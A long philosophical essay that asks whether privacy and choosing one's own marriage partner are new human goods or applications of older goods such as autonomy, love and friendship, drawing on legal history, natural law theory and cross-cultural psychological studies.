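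Her relationships also went on as before. She chose how to behave with her husband, her sister and her colleagues, and none of them treated her any differently, so on Rachels's account nothing is missing. But on Fried's account, intimacy depends on sharing what other people don't know, so her marriage was less intimate than she thought, because a stranger heard every confidence. This is hard to believe, because couples with thin walls and nosy neighbours seem to be just as close as other couples.

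A better suggestion is that the watcher has acquired a one-sided relationship with her, but this is a loss only because she didn't choose it. He knows her moods and her debts, and she doesn't know his name. Readers of a novelist's memoirs may also know the novelist very well, and she is probably pleased about it because she decided to tell them. The explanation therefore has to come from autonomy.

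The watcher didn't remove any of the woman's options or change her values, so on Hooker's account of autonomy she was as autonomous as before. The German constitutional court gave a better-known argument linking privacy to autonomy in its 1983 ruling on a census law. It held that people who can't tell what others know about them are less free to make their own plans and decisions. This is true of people who suspect that somebody is watching, but the woman never did.

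Stanley Benn, in an essay in the same anthology as Thomson's, argued that secret observation deceives people about their own situation and so frustrates their attempts to choose rationally. The woman sang, cried and argued with the radio because she believed she was alone. Benn's argument identifies a loss, but everybody acts on many false beliefs. If she also sang because she wrongly thought she had a good voice, few people would say that her autonomy had suffered. Her false belief about being alone seems more serious because being alone matters more, and the argument was meant to explain why it does.

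Her life was also not what she wanted it to be. A desire theorist can say that she wanted nobody to watch her and somebody did. Defenders of an objective list can't give this answer unless they accept that getting what one wants is good in itself. They would then have to accept that getting a saucer of mud is good for someone who wants one, as in Hooker's example.

The best defence of the application reply is that autonomy includes authority over one's own life as well as having options. Suppose a neighbour borrows the woman's bicycle every night and returns it, clean and oiled, before she wakes. She never misses a ride, but he has repeatedly made a decision that belonged to her. The watcher also made her decision when he chose who would see her evenings. This explains why she lost something even though nothing she could do or feel had changed. The same explanation applies to the bicycle,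 so it doesn't assume that privacy has a separate value.

But we also need to know what she has authority over. Suppose a man across the street never looks at her but thinks about her every evening for ten years, which she would dislike just as much. He has gone against her wishes too, but few people would say he made a decision that was hers to make. To explain why watching is different from thinking, we have to say that she should be able to control who sees her at home, which looks like the value of privacy again.

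A defender can answer that every account of autonomy has limits of this kind. A woman may choose her own husband but not her neighbour's, and nobody regards that limit as a further good. This is true, but that limit exists because the neighbour is the one who has to live with her husband. If being watched has no effects at all, it is harder to see why a person should have authority over it, unless being unwatched is good in itself.

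Believers in a distinct good can say just that. The woman wanted to be alone in the evenings, and she wasn't. She had the feeling of solitude without the solitude, rather as the teacher whose pupil copied his answers had the feeling of success. They can add that privacy and autonomy come apart in both directions:

- A woman who agrees to live in a house full of cameras for a television programme, and can walk out at any time, has her autonomy but no privacy.
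- A prisoner whose guards never look into his cell has privacy but very little autonomy.

If privacy were only a kind of autonomy, the woman on television would have lost nothing. An obvious reply is that she has lost other goods on the usual lists, because she can't relax and she can't talk to her friends without an audience.

There are two reasons to be careful with the example of the undetected watcher. One is that he is hard to believe in. Real watchers tell their friends, keep photographs and get caught, and they have shaped our reactions to spying. Someone who says the woman is worse off may be reacting to a risk that the example rules out.

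The watcher also clearly wronged her, and it is easy to confuse being wronged with being worse off. We can change the case to remove the wrong. A bedridden man's faulty radio picks up every sound in the woman's house, and he thinks he is listening to a long-running play. He has done nothing wrong, but a stranger still hears her evenings. If the watcher made her life worse by ending her solitude, so did this listener. Some people will think that he did, but probably with much less conviction. So a good part of the reaction to the watcher seems to concern his conduct, and the remainder, if there is one, is small.

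### The same dispute among lawyers

American lawyers had a version of this argument long before Thomson. In 1890, Warren and Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* that existing law could protect people from gossiping newspapers and from new cameras that could photograph them without their knowledge.

1. Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters and diaries. In 1849 an English court even forbade a printed description of some etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure.
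2. Ownership of the text can't explain this protection. If a man writes in his diary that he didn't dine with his wife on a certain day, nobody may publish the fact, even in other words. What the law protects is the fact, and a fact isn't property in the ordinary sense.
3. Contract and trust can't explain it either, because the protection also holds against strangers who never promised anything.
4. So the courts must have been applying a broader principle, that of "an inviolate personality", and judges need no new principle to protect people from photographers.

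Warren and Brandeis give the application reply in an almost pure form when they say in a footnote that the further protection would be "merely another application of an existing rule". They also explain why nobody had asked for this protection earlier. When taking a portrait required the sitter's cooperation, a contract with the photographer was enough protection.

But Warren and Brandeis found their principle by ruling out the alternatives and naming what was left. Someone who thought privacy was a new value could have done the same. Their essay also opens by saying that political, social and economic changes "entail the recognition of new rights", which is the other side's view. The second step is awkward for Thomson, since ownership is one of her two main headings. Warren and Brandeis do say that property "in its widest sense" covers their principle, but only because that sense includes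 the right to an inviolate personality.

Courts came to accept a right to privacy, and in 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser found that it covered four different wrongs: intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs, publishing embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light in public, and using someone's likeness for one's own advantage. If legal privacy covers only these wrongs, much of it seems reducible to older goods. Using a stranger's face to sell flour is rather like theft, and putting him in a false light is rather like libel.

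Edward Bloustein replied in 1964 that Prosser had missed what the four privacy torts have in common, which is that each is an affront to human dignity. He thought Warren and Brandeis had meant dignity by "inviolate personality," though he admitted that both terms are somewhat vague. Dignity fits some of the torts better than others, since a person whose face appears on a flour packet may be annoyed mainly because nobody paid him.

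Ferdinand Schoeman later separated two claims that people tend to conflate in such disputes. The coherence thesis is that most privacy claims have something in common, and the distinctiveness thesis is that the principles justifying them are special to privacy. Thomson denies both. Bloustein's argument, if it works, establishes coherence but not distinctiveness, because dignity also explains what is wrong with slavery and public humiliation. The distinctiveness thesis is the relevant one for lists of goods, because if dignity explains privacy, a list that includes dignity needs no separate entry for privacy. But Rice, Fletcher, Hooker, Reichlin and Frankena all also omit dignity, so at least one of their lists may still be too short.

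### What it means that several reductions half succeed

Each of these explanations is partly right, but none fits every case. They all fit one that Milan Kundera describes. In 1970 or 1971, the Czech police broadcast a man named Prochazka's private conversations with a friend as a radio serial. Prochazka had slandered his friends and told dirty jokes, as people do in private, and the broadcasts nearly ruined him. The table shows which of three old goods explains what the person loses in this case and in three harder ones.

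| Case | Pleasure | Relationships | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police broadcast Prochazka's conversations | yes | yes | yes |
| A volunteer lives among cameras and may leave at any time | partly | yes | no |
| A peeper looks into an empty bathroom | no | no | only as authority over who may look |
| A watcher whom nobody detects | no | only on Fried's view | only as authority over who may look |

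This pattern would not surprise the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who agrees with Thomson that privacy isn't one thing. He says the various things people call privacy are "disparate goods", many of them very important, which we have quite different reasons to promote. Mark Navin and Ann Cudd's *Introduction* (2018) to a collection of essays gives a similar impression, with intimacy, trust, dignity, self-respect, property rights and the prevention of fraud among the benefits of privacy. Similarly, exercise is good for the heart, cheers people up and helps some of them make friends. Each of these benefits explains only part of its value, but few people think exercise needs its own place on a list of intrinsic goods.

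Even people who think privacy is valuable in itself often give reasons of this kind. The philosopher Adam Moore, who defines privacy as control over access to oneself, considers it an essential part of human flourishing, along with health and education. But his evidence is that people suffer when they don't have enough of this control, which a hedonist could also accept.

The case against reduction is that some of its successes depend partly on expanding the older goods or leaving them vague. Thomson needed a right that your belongings not be looked at, which few people knew they had before they read her. Autonomy explains the undetected watcher only if it includes authority over who may look, which Hooker's definition doesn't mention. Dignity covers all of Prosser's wrongs partly because it is vague. If an older good has to be stretched to cover a case, the fact that it then covers the case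 is weak evidence that the newly recognized good was part of it all along. Moody-Adams would call the stretching a deeper grasp of autonomy, and perhaps it is, but then a list that defines autonomy as Hooker does is incomplete.

We would also expect this pattern if privacy were a mixed good, like the family dinner, and some kinds of privacy do seem to be. A couple at home in the evening with nobody listening have ease, affection and control over their own affairs, and each of these goods depends on the others. They can tease each other because they are at ease, and they are at ease because nobody else can hear. A quiet hotel room, a long letter and a form listing who may see their records would give them some of each good separately, but would be a poor substitute. The privacy of medical records is different, because a patient would probably not mind who knew her blood group if a hospital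 could guarantee that nobody would ever misuse it.

The home is also where privacy can do most harm. Feminist critics such as Catharine MacKinnon have argued that it shields husbands who abuse their wives from outside interference. If being unobserved were good in itself, there would be something good about a violent husband being unobserved at home. Someone who thinks privacy is a distinct good can accept this, just as a hedonist accepts that a torturer's pleasure is good for the torturer. But it seems more plausible that the value of privacy at home depends largely on what happens there, as we would expect if domestic privacy is a mixture.

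If older goods don't explain everything good about privacy, what remains needn't be a recent good. Liao, a philosopher writing on personal information, distinguishes general categories from their contents, which change over time. Personal communication, for example, meant speech for our earliest ancestors, later meant letters, and now includes email and text messages. On such a view, privacy may itself be an abstract good that takes new forms. The application reply would then be half right, because the good would be old, but the short lists would always have lacked it.

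Partial success therefore supports reduction for the kinds of privacy that people would give up if they could get the benefits another way, which probably include most of what data protection laws cover. It counts against reduction for privacy at home, where the benefits come together and people would not accept them separately. The case of the undetected watcher adds little to either side, since it establishes at most a small loss that a generous definition of autonomy might cover.

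## What choosing one's own partner adds to love and freedom

Choosing whom to marry seems to involve love, freedom and pleasure, all of which philosophers listed as goods long before most people could choose their spouses. Raz nevertheless thinks marriage by choice brought something new. He mentions "monogamous marriage between partners chosen by each other" alongside opera, as a form that grew out of earlier practices and had its own excellences. He doesn't say what those excellences are, so his opponents can ask whether they are anything more than love and freedom.

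Raz considers the objection that an intimate relationship, unlike an opera, needs no social practice, only two people who have the right feelings and act on them. He replies that society shapes both the feelings and the actions that suit them. A man who kneels with a ring, for example, is proposing only because other people have proposed that way. But this may show only that people express love differently in different places, just as they greet friends by bowing in one country and shaking hands in another.

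"Chosen" can mean that a daughter has the power to refuse a man her parents propose, or that she has the power to look for a man herself. Many parents who allow her to refuse don't allow her to look. Marriage by consent requires only the power to refuse, and the Catholic Church has long taught that consent is what makes a marriage. The power to look became widely prized only recently.

### Why Grisez and Finnis added marriage to their list

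Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher, worked on the theory of basic goods with Finnis. A list they published with Joseph Boyle in 1987 left out marriage. They supposed the couple's relationship came under friendship, and having and raising children under life and other goods. This was the application reply for the case of marriage, and Grisez soon gave it up. He explains why in a footnote to his treatise *Living a Christian Life* (1993), in the chapter that Catholic Bridge hosts online as *Marriage, Sexual Acts, and Family Life*.

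Finnis agreed with him. *The Good of Marriage and the Morality of Sexual Relations* (Finnis 1998) calls marriage a basic human good, and his postscript to the 2011 edition of *Natural Law and Natural Rights* adds it to the list. The list still has seven goods, because by then Finnis counted aesthetic experience as part of knowledge. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* also lists seven goods, with marriage and friendship as separate entries. Finnis suggests that the amended list is probably complete, but this is harder to believe because he was nearly as confident about the original.

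Grisez gives three reasons why friendship and life don't cover marriage. One is that people who marry seem to want a single good with many sides, not several separate goods. That is true of most couples, but also of people who cook a family dinner. If it were enough to make something a basic good, there would be a great many basic goods, and Finnis could no longer treat most human pursuits as combinations of a few.

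Grisez also gives a more technical reason. He holds that the good of a thing is the fullness of what that thing is, and that no basic good reduces to another. If the good of marriage were really several basic goods, marriage would not be one reality. But the Church teaches that it is one, so it must have a good of its own. Someone who doesn't accept the Church's authority has little reason to agree. Even someone who does could doubt that one thing must have one basic good. A choir is one thing, though its members may sing in it for the music, the company and the worship.

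His best reason is that a marriage, unlike a friendship, can't end, even though the affection between spouses may count as friendship. People who believe in divorce will reject this, but they can accept that marriage includes a promise to stay together, which ordinary friendship doesn't. A husband who disappears for ten years has broken that promise, whereas friends who lose touch for ten years haven't broken any. Whether marriage needs its own entry on a list of goods depends on how broad the existing entry is. It fits badly under "friendship", but "loving relationships", the heading on Rice's list, can include people who have promised to stay together.

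Some Catholic critics think the revision went too far. Robertson (2016), in *Is Marriage a Basic Good?*, calls it a departure from the traditional view that marriage exists ultimately for having and raising children. Grisez admits that much of the tradition is against him. He quotes Augustine as saying that people should seek wisdom, health and friendship for their own sake. In the same passage, Augustine puts marriage with food, drink and sleep among things necessary for something else. Fullam (2022) points out that Augustine also begins his main work on marriage by describing it as a kind of friendship.

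Finnis finds a better precedent in Aquinas, who counted the union of man and woman among the basic goods and had a Roman legal definition of marriage in mind. So Finnis thinks marriage is a very old good that he and his colleagues had wrongly classed under friendship. If he is right, the case is evidence that short lists of basic goods are incomplete, but it doesn't support Raz's claim that new practices create new goods.

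Other critics object to how Finnis and Grisez use the new entry. Finnis and Grisez define marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and argue that homosexual acts violate this good. The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman complained that Aquinas never showed what human good such acts would frustrate. Finnis replied that the good is marriage itself, and that Koppelman had overlooked the argument. But this reply works only if marriage is a basic good with exactly the boundaries Finnis gives it. If the good of marriage were friendship with a lifelong promise, two men could have it. Adding a good to the list can therefore settle a moral dispute by definition.

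In a later symposium, Finnis answers a critic named Hope, who argues that nobody can fully separate his understanding of the basic goods from the local morality he grew up with. Marriage is a good example for Hope, because Grisez himself says that people in non-Christian societies often don't see that marriage should be exclusive, and hardly ever see that it should be permanent.

The good of marriage that Grisez and Finnis added to their list doesn't include choosing one's partner. Grisez holds that a couple can marry without erotic desire or feelings of affection, as long as each commits to the other. He considers a society where a father gives his daughter to a man in exchange for two cows. If nobody asks her and she doesn't agree, Grisez says the result is enslavement and rape, not marriage. But if she finds the arrangement satisfactory and willingly cooperates, the marriage is valid.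 So she must be able to agree or refuse, but she needn't have looked for a husband herself. Grisez had decided that friendship and life left out something important about marriage, but he didn't think choosing one's partner was part of it.

### Could someone have derived it from love or freedom?

Suppose someone in 1400 had a list of goods that included love and autonomy, and used it to work out which marriages would be best. Would he have concluded from either good that people should choose their own partners?

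Autonomy alone doesn't explain why choosing one's own partner is especially important. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* sets out Raz's three conditions for an autonomous life: the person has the capacity for it, has enough significant options, and is free from coercion and manipulation by others. A woman who chooses her work, her friends, her religion and where she lives, but leaves it to her parents to find her a husband, may well meet these conditions if her parents don't bully or deceive her. One can object that marriage is too important to leave to anybody else, but one has to talk about intimacy and love to explain why.

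Other accounts of autonomy, such as those Hooker considers, might imply a different conclusion about her. The choice of account matters in practice because liberal philosophers such as Will Kymlicka appeal to autonomy when they ask which practices a state should accommodate, as a chapter on the *Arranged Marriage Debate in Britain* describes.

In addition, autonomy belongs to one person, whereas partners who choose each other have to make two choices that match. A rich man who could marry any girl in the village, whatever she thought about it, had all the freedom he wanted, but he didn't have a wife who had chosen him. A woman who is free to choose any man she likes still has her autonomy if the man she chooses prefers her sister, but the two haven't chosen each other.

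According to *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, Raz thinks that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good. The chapter concludes that this is too strong. If Raz is right, choosing a cruel husband has no value, and the value of choosing always depends on what one chooses. Even on a milder view, freedom to choose a partner seems worth more to those who choose well. This makes it hard to value the freedom and the marriage separately and then add the two.

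Love would not have led the man in 1400 to the idea that people should choose their own partners either. People don't choose their parents, siblings or children, and they love them anyway, so he had no reason to think that love requires choice. But love is a reason not to separate two people who are already in love. If he also valued freedom, he could have concluded that people who love each other should be allowed to marry. He might have got that idea from old stories about lovers whose families keep them apart.

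This is a success for the application reply, and it may explain most of what people mean when they say that everyone should be free to choose a spouse. But it only covers what parents shouldn't prevent, not whether finding one's own partner makes a marriage any better when the parents would have picked the same man.

### How old is romantic love?

The application reply requires love to be an old good, and some scholars have doubted that it is. According to The World's *Does the West have a monopoly on romantic love?* (2014), some still think that troubadours invented romantic love in medieval Europe. The best-known evidence against this comes from Jankowiak and Fischer's 1992 survey. *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love* reviewed other researchers' accounts of 166 societies for signs that people there fell in love, such as love poetry and elopement, and found them in 147, or 88.5%.

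According to *Isn't It Romantic*, the researchers who did the survey attributed the results for the other 19 societies to the limits of their method, not to an absence of love. This explanation favors their own conclusion, but there is a reason to believe it. In 1936 the anthropologist Ralph Linton compared people capable of Hollywood-style romance with people who have epileptic fits, and suggested that with some encouragement anybody could imitate either. *Love and Structure* argues that anthropologists generally accepted Linton's view and that it affected what they studied. If few of them looked for love, gaps in their reports are weak evidence that it was absent.

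The more serious criticism is that the standard was low. One good sign of love was enough to count a society, so the 88.5% figure doesn't show how many people fall in love, or that love was common in any particular society. In *Is Romantic Love a Western Invention?*, Stewart-Williams describes a later study that partly answers this criticism. It measured passion, intimacy and commitment in ten societies and found all three in each, at similar levels.

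Neither study shows that people valued choosing a partner. Elopement is the closest evidence, since couples who run away together want to marry despite someone's objections. But they may want only each other, and not the freedom to choose. If their parents had relented and arranged the match, most would presumably have been delighted, and few would have complained about losing the chance to choose for themselves.

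Anthropologists distinguish whether people fall in love from whether love is a basis for marriage. The application reply suggests that love should matter more in choosing a spouse where young couples can live independently of their parents. But two studies of non-industrial societies found that love was more often a basis for marriage where couples did not set up a home of their own. De Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2023) set out to explain this finding in *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*. Perhaps a young wife who moves in with her husband's family needs his affection more than one who has her own home. A defender of the application reply can accept that explanation, but wouldn't have predicted the result.

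*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Prototypes of Courtship Processes* (2020), a study of Turkey, the United States, Lithuania and Spain, suggests that courtship is moving towards individual autonomy and the satisfaction of personal desires, "even at the expense of interpersonal interests". The study warns against generalizing from four countries. But if the finding is right, more freedom to choose a partner doesn't always bring more of what is good about relationships.

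### Satisfaction in arranged and self-chosen marriages

Studies disagree about whether people who chose their partners are happier with their marriages, as one might expect them to be if choosing one's partner is good. They disagree partly because "arranged" covers everything from couples who meet at the wedding to couples whose parents merely introduced them.

The best evidence in favour of choice comes from societies where chosen and arranged marriages are both common. In *Love Matches and Arranged Marriages* (1990), Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte studied a random sample of 586 women in the Chinese city of Chengdu who were or had been married. Women who had chosen their husbands were more satisfied than women whose families had chosen for them, regardless of when they married. In *Determinants of Marital Quality in an Arranged Marriage Society* (2013), Keera Allendorf and Dirgha Ghimire asked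 people in Nepal's Chitwan Valley 29 questions about satisfaction, communication, time together, problems and disagreements. People who had taken part in choosing their spouse reported better marriages, though most of the variation in marital quality remained unexplained.

Smaller studies have found no advantage. In a 2012 paper, Pamela Regan and two colleagues compared 28 people in arranged marriages with 30 in love marriages, all Indians living in the United States. The two groups reported about the same love, satisfaction and commitment. A 1982 study of 50 couples in Jaipur, India, by Usha Gupta and Pushpa Singh is famous for finding that love marriages began with more love but that arranged marriages later overtook them. However, Gupta and Singh compared different couples at different stages of marriage, and each group was very small, so their study is weak evidence that love grows in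 arranged marriages and fades in love marriages.

Even the larger studies can't show that choosing made the difference. Women in Chengdu who chose their husbands may already have had kinder parents or more schooling. Divorce also distorts the comparison if unhappy couples who chose each other find it easier to separate, because those who stay married will look happier. And people who expected passion may give a decent marriage a lower score than people who expected only a reliable husband would.

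No sample can settle whether choosing one's own partner is good in itself, because satisfaction scores measure how people feel about their marriages, and choosing may be good in a way that doesn't affect the scores. Suppose a matchmaker could guarantee every client a marriage rated nine out of ten, while people who looked for themselves averaged seven. Many would still prefer to look, perhaps foolishly, but without misunderstanding the numbers. High scores among people who chose their partners wouldn't show that choosing is good in itself either, since they may have found better partners than their parents would have found for them.

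### When somebody else chooses

Experiments can separate the effects of choosing from the effects of what is chosen, though only for small matters. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to 105 children in San Francisco, aged seven to nine. About half were Anglo American and half Asian American. Some children chose which kind of puzzle to do. Others did a kind that the experimenter had chosen, or that they believed their mothers had chosen. The researchers counted how many puzzles the children solved and how long they kept playing when they were free to stop.

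The Anglo American children did best when they chose for themselves and much worse when anyone else chose, including their mothers. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. A second experiment, with older children playing a computer math game, produced a similar pattern. The choices were trivial, such as the name of a spaceship, but the Asian American children did best when they thought their own classmates had made them.

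These results count against the idea that people everywhere are more motivated by their own choices. They are weaker evidence about marriage, because a child who dislikes her puzzle can soon have another one. They also don't show that children who worked harder on what their mothers chose were better off because of that choice. But the experiments make it easier to believe a woman who says that her parents' choice of husband feels like her own.

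Later experiments suggest that having a choice matters less to children who feel close to the adult who chooses for them. *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), by Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam, reports three such experiments, each with between 52 and 58 Chinese children in Hong Kong. In a larger study of 259 children, those who felt that they were acting willingly were more motivated, even if they were close to the adults. So perhaps it matters most that people endorse what they are doing, whether or not they chose it. In marriage, this would make the power to refuse a partner more important than the power to look for one.

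### Choosing and being chosen

To find out whether choice and love are worth more together than separately, we have to compare four couples. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| | They love each other | They don't love each other |
|---|---|---|
| They found each other | 10 | 1 |
| Their families matched them, with their consent | 8 | 0 |

Having chosen one's partner adds 1 for couples who aren't in love and 2 for couples who are. The extra point is what Moore called w, the value that belongs to the combination. If choosing added 1 in both cases, w would be 0, and love and freedom would account for all the value. None of the satisfaction studies sorts couples this way, so we have to rely on judgement.

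Love and freedom seem likely to have some combined value beyond what each has alone. People in love like to tell the story of how they met, and to hear that the other person noticed them first. Suppose a man learns that his father secretly paid his wife to go out with him, though she came to love him afterwards. They love each other and he chose her freely, but most people would still understand why he is upset. He thought she had picked him because she liked him, so he was wrong about how her love and her freedom were connected at the start.

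Friendship is an old good that already connects love and freedom. People have nearly always chosen their friends, and Aristotle held that friendship involves choice as well as feeling. A man who discovered that his best friend had originally been paid to keep him company would be upset that the friend hadn't chosen him out of affection. So friendship might have led people to value choosing a partner, even though neither love in general nor autonomy would have. Anyone who thought of husband and wife as friends, as Augustine sometimes did, could have asked why people choose their other friends but not their spouse. Many people in the past didn't ask because they thought of marriage as an alliance between families, or of wives as inferior to their husbands. On this account, choosing a spouse follows from taking the friendship in marriage seriously, which supports the application reply better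 than appealing to autonomy and love separately.

Friendship doesn't offer quite everything that choosing a partner does, because one can choose any number of friends. A woman who chooses her husband gives up the other partners she might have had, and he does the same for her. Being somebody's only choice is different from being one of several people they like, and this may be the excellence that Raz had in mind. Couples in arranged marriages can have it too. A couple whose parents matched them in their twenties may reach fifty in a country where either could leave without shame or poverty. If both stay because they would rather be with each other than with anybody else, they have also chosen each other.

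## Are the abstract goods really old, and could they have predicted the new ones?

Defenders of the application reply appeal to autonomy more than to any other abstract good, both for privacy and for the choice of a spouse. They assume that autonomy is an old good and that it helps explain the newer ones, so that someone who understood it well could have seen why privacy was worth having before most people thought so. If autonomy is no older than those goods, the same problem arises for autonomy. And if people gave the word its present breadth after they had accepted those goods, it is no surprise that the goods fit.

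A good, the concept of it and the word for it can have different ages. Sailors who ate lemons in the 1740s benefited from vitamin C, though nobody had the concept or the word until the twentieth century. The word "atom" is older than the modern concept, because the ancient Greeks used it for something that could not be split. So a philosopher can't show that autonomy is an old good by finding the word in an old book, or that it is a new one by failing to find it.

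### The word and the concept

The word "autonomy" is ancient. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Kant's Legacy*, it was a political term describing a Greek city that made its own laws instead of living under another city's. Political writers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries still applied it to states. Immanuel Kant took it from them and applied it to morality, as the historian of philosophy Jerome Schneewind (1997) explains in *The invention of autonomy*. Kant thought that morality centres on a law that human beings impose on themselves, and that imposing it gives them a motive to obey it.

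Schneewind traces a looser idea of moral self-government back at least to St Paul, who wrote that the gentiles were "a law unto themselves". People who govern themselves in this sense can tell right from wrong without an authority to instruct or threaten them. Kant's view went much further, and Schneewind thinks it was new. In *Themes in the history of modern moral philosophy* (1997), he says that Kant invented autonomy rather than discovered it, because Kant's version requires a freedom outside ordinary cause and effect, and Schneewind sees no good evidence that people have it. He admits that readers who disagree may prefer "discovery". So even a historian who knows the texts has to take a philosophical position before he can date autonomy itself.

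Kant's concept of autonomy also differs from the one on the lists of goods. O'Neill (2003) points out in *Autonomy* that Kant called principles autonomous, not people or their choices. Roughly, a principle is autonomous if everybody could adopt it as a law. "Break promises when it suits you" is not, however carefully somebody has chosen it. Hooker's autonomy is a feature of a person's life and requires important options and considered values. It comes more from John Stuart Mill, who in 1859 praised people who choose their own plan of life. The concept on the lists is therefore only about thirty years older than Warren and Brandeis's essay on the right to privacy.

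### Ancient and modern liberty

The lists could name freedom instead of autonomy, which is a much newer word in its personal sense. But freedom may not have meant the same thing to the people who first prized it. *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture the French politician Benjamin Constant gave in 1819, is the classic statement of this doubt. He said that liberty, to his contemporaries, meant being safe from arbitrary arrest and free to speak, choose a profession, use or waste their property, travel, worship, meet other people and spend their days as they liked. To a Greek or Roman citizen, it meant a share in power. He voted on wars and laws in the public square, and accepted that the community could regulate nearly everything else he did. Constant's examples included Sparta, where the authorities took offence when the musician Terpander wanted to add a string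 to his lyre, and a young man could not freely visit his own bride.

Constant attributed the difference to the conditions in which people lived. The ancient republics were small, nearly always at war, and dependent on slaves, so each citizen's vote mattered and he had the leisure to use it. In a large trading country one voter hardly matters, and commerce makes people want governments to leave them alone. Constant thought Athens left its citizens more freedom than the other Greek republics did because it traded more.

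Constant's view is closer to the application reply than it first appears. He said that the ancients, when they gave up independence for political power, "sacrificed less to obtain more", not that independence was worthless to a Spartan. That suggests independence was the same good for ancients and moderns, but that the ancients lost less by giving it up.

Constant's list of modern liberties gives the reply less support if we ask what his audience could have learned from it. He had a clear idea of individual liberty and defended it all his life. He also complained that ancient states watched people's private lives, but his list includes neither privacy nor the choice of a spouse. In the France of 1819, a man of twenty-four still needed his father's consent to marry. We can put the choice of a spouse under the freedom to meet other people or to spend one's days as one likes, but a father in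 the audience could have agreed with every item and still chosen his daughter's husband. This is only weak evidence, because Constant was contrasting two kinds of state and not trying to list everything that liberty implies.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, also thinks that individual liberty is a modern ideal. He finds scarcely any discussion of it as a conscious political aim in the ancient world, whether among the Greeks and Romans, the Jews or the Chinese. He traces the sense of privacy, of personal relationships as "something sacred in its own right", to a conception of freedom that in its developed form is scarcely older than the Renaissance or the Reformation.

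Berlin partly supports the application reply, because he too derives privacy from freedom. But he considers that freedom recent as well, so a list of goods written in 1300 would have lacked both. Defenders of the reply can make more use of his reservation that he is discussing liberty as an ideal, "as opposed to its actual existence". A shepherd left alone for months had plenty of liberty, whether or not he ever thought about it. Berlin also holds that an Egyptian peasant needs the same freedom as professors and millionaires, although the peasant may need medicine first. So he seems to regard freedom as a permanent good and only its prestige as modern.

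### Freedom outside the West

The economist Amartya Sen doubts that even the ideal is so recent or so Western. In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* (1996), he quotes Berlin's remark about the ancient world and accepts that Aristotle's work contains general defences of freedom, but says they are no harder to find in Asia. The inscriptions of Ashoka, who ruled much of India in the third century BC, treat tolerance and liberty as central to a good society, and the Buddha described nirvana in the language of freedom. In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), Sen recalls Thomas Paine's complaint in 1776 that Asia had "long expelled" freedom. An article on the Indian news site Rediff adds that Aristotle wanted freedom only for free men, excluding women and slaves, whereas Ashoka made no such exceptions when he wrote about tolerance.

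Sen's examples are good evidence that people in many places have praised freedom in general terms for over two thousand years, but weaker evidence that they were all praising the same thing. Ashoka's main concern was that religious sects should respect one another. The Buddha meant freedom from craving, which would count against insisting on marrying someone because one has fallen in love. And the older the abstract good is, the harder it is to explain why it took so long to lead to the specific one. If Ashoka's subjects already had the idea of freedom, their society went more than twenty centuries without concluding that young people should find their own partners.

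A defender can say that conditions were unsuitable, since most young people depended on their families for land and food. That explains why few could act on the conclusion, but not why so few drew it even as a wish, since people who could not afford meat still knew that they wanted it.

### Do people everywhere benefit from autonomy?

Psychologists have also studied how old autonomy is as a good by asking whether people benefit from it even in countries that don't emphasize it. *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) reports data from 828 university students in Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Four of the six samples come from an earlier study, *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), which Chirkov wrote with Richard Ryan and two others.

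Chirkov's method depends on a distinction between what people do and why they do it. He showed the students twenty-four practices, six of each of four types, and asked why they did each one or would do it. They then rated four kinds of reason:

- They would get a reward or avoid a punishment.
- They would win approval or avoid feeling guilty.
- The practice was important to them.
- They had thought about the practice and fully chosen it.

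The researchers combined the ratings into an index that rises as the willing reasons outweigh the pressured ones. The table gives the average for each type of practice, with one of the six practices as a label.

| Country | Cultivating one's own identity | Keeping harmony in one's groups | Working in competition with others | Sacrificing self-interest for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
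| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

The students' answers suggest that autonomy isn't simply individualism under another name. If it were, students should be willing when they put themselves first and feel pressured when they put the group first. But Brazilian students were nearly as willing to keep harmony as to be themselves, and Korean, Russian and Turkish students gave more willing reasons for cultivating an identity than Americans or Canadians did. Only the American students gave pressured reasons on balance when asked about sacrificing themselves for the group. In all six countries, students with higher autonomy scores also reported greater well-being.

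Other studies measured whether adults support young people's autonomy, for example by listening to their opinions and giving them options. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) questioned 264 high-school students in Russia and the United States. The Russians saw their parents and teachers as more controlling, but in both countries students whose parents supported their autonomy felt better. A student one standard deviation above average in parental support was roughly 0.39 standard deviations above average in well-being. *Cultural context and psychological needs in Canada and Brazil* (2005), by Chirkov, Ryan and Chelsea Willness, extended the comparison to university students, and the figures were 0.35 for Canadian parents and 0.36 for Brazilian ones. Chirkov also cites a study in Pakistan, where parents value obedience highly. Support for autonomy was good for boys and girls there too, and it helped them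 make their parents' values their own, including the "acceptance of others' will".

Students filled in these questionnaires only once, so the results can't show that autonomy caused the well-being. Happier students may remember their parents as kinder. We also can't learn much about peasants in 1400 from modern students. But the figures are impressively similar, as we would expect if autonomy were good for people whether or not their culture prized it.

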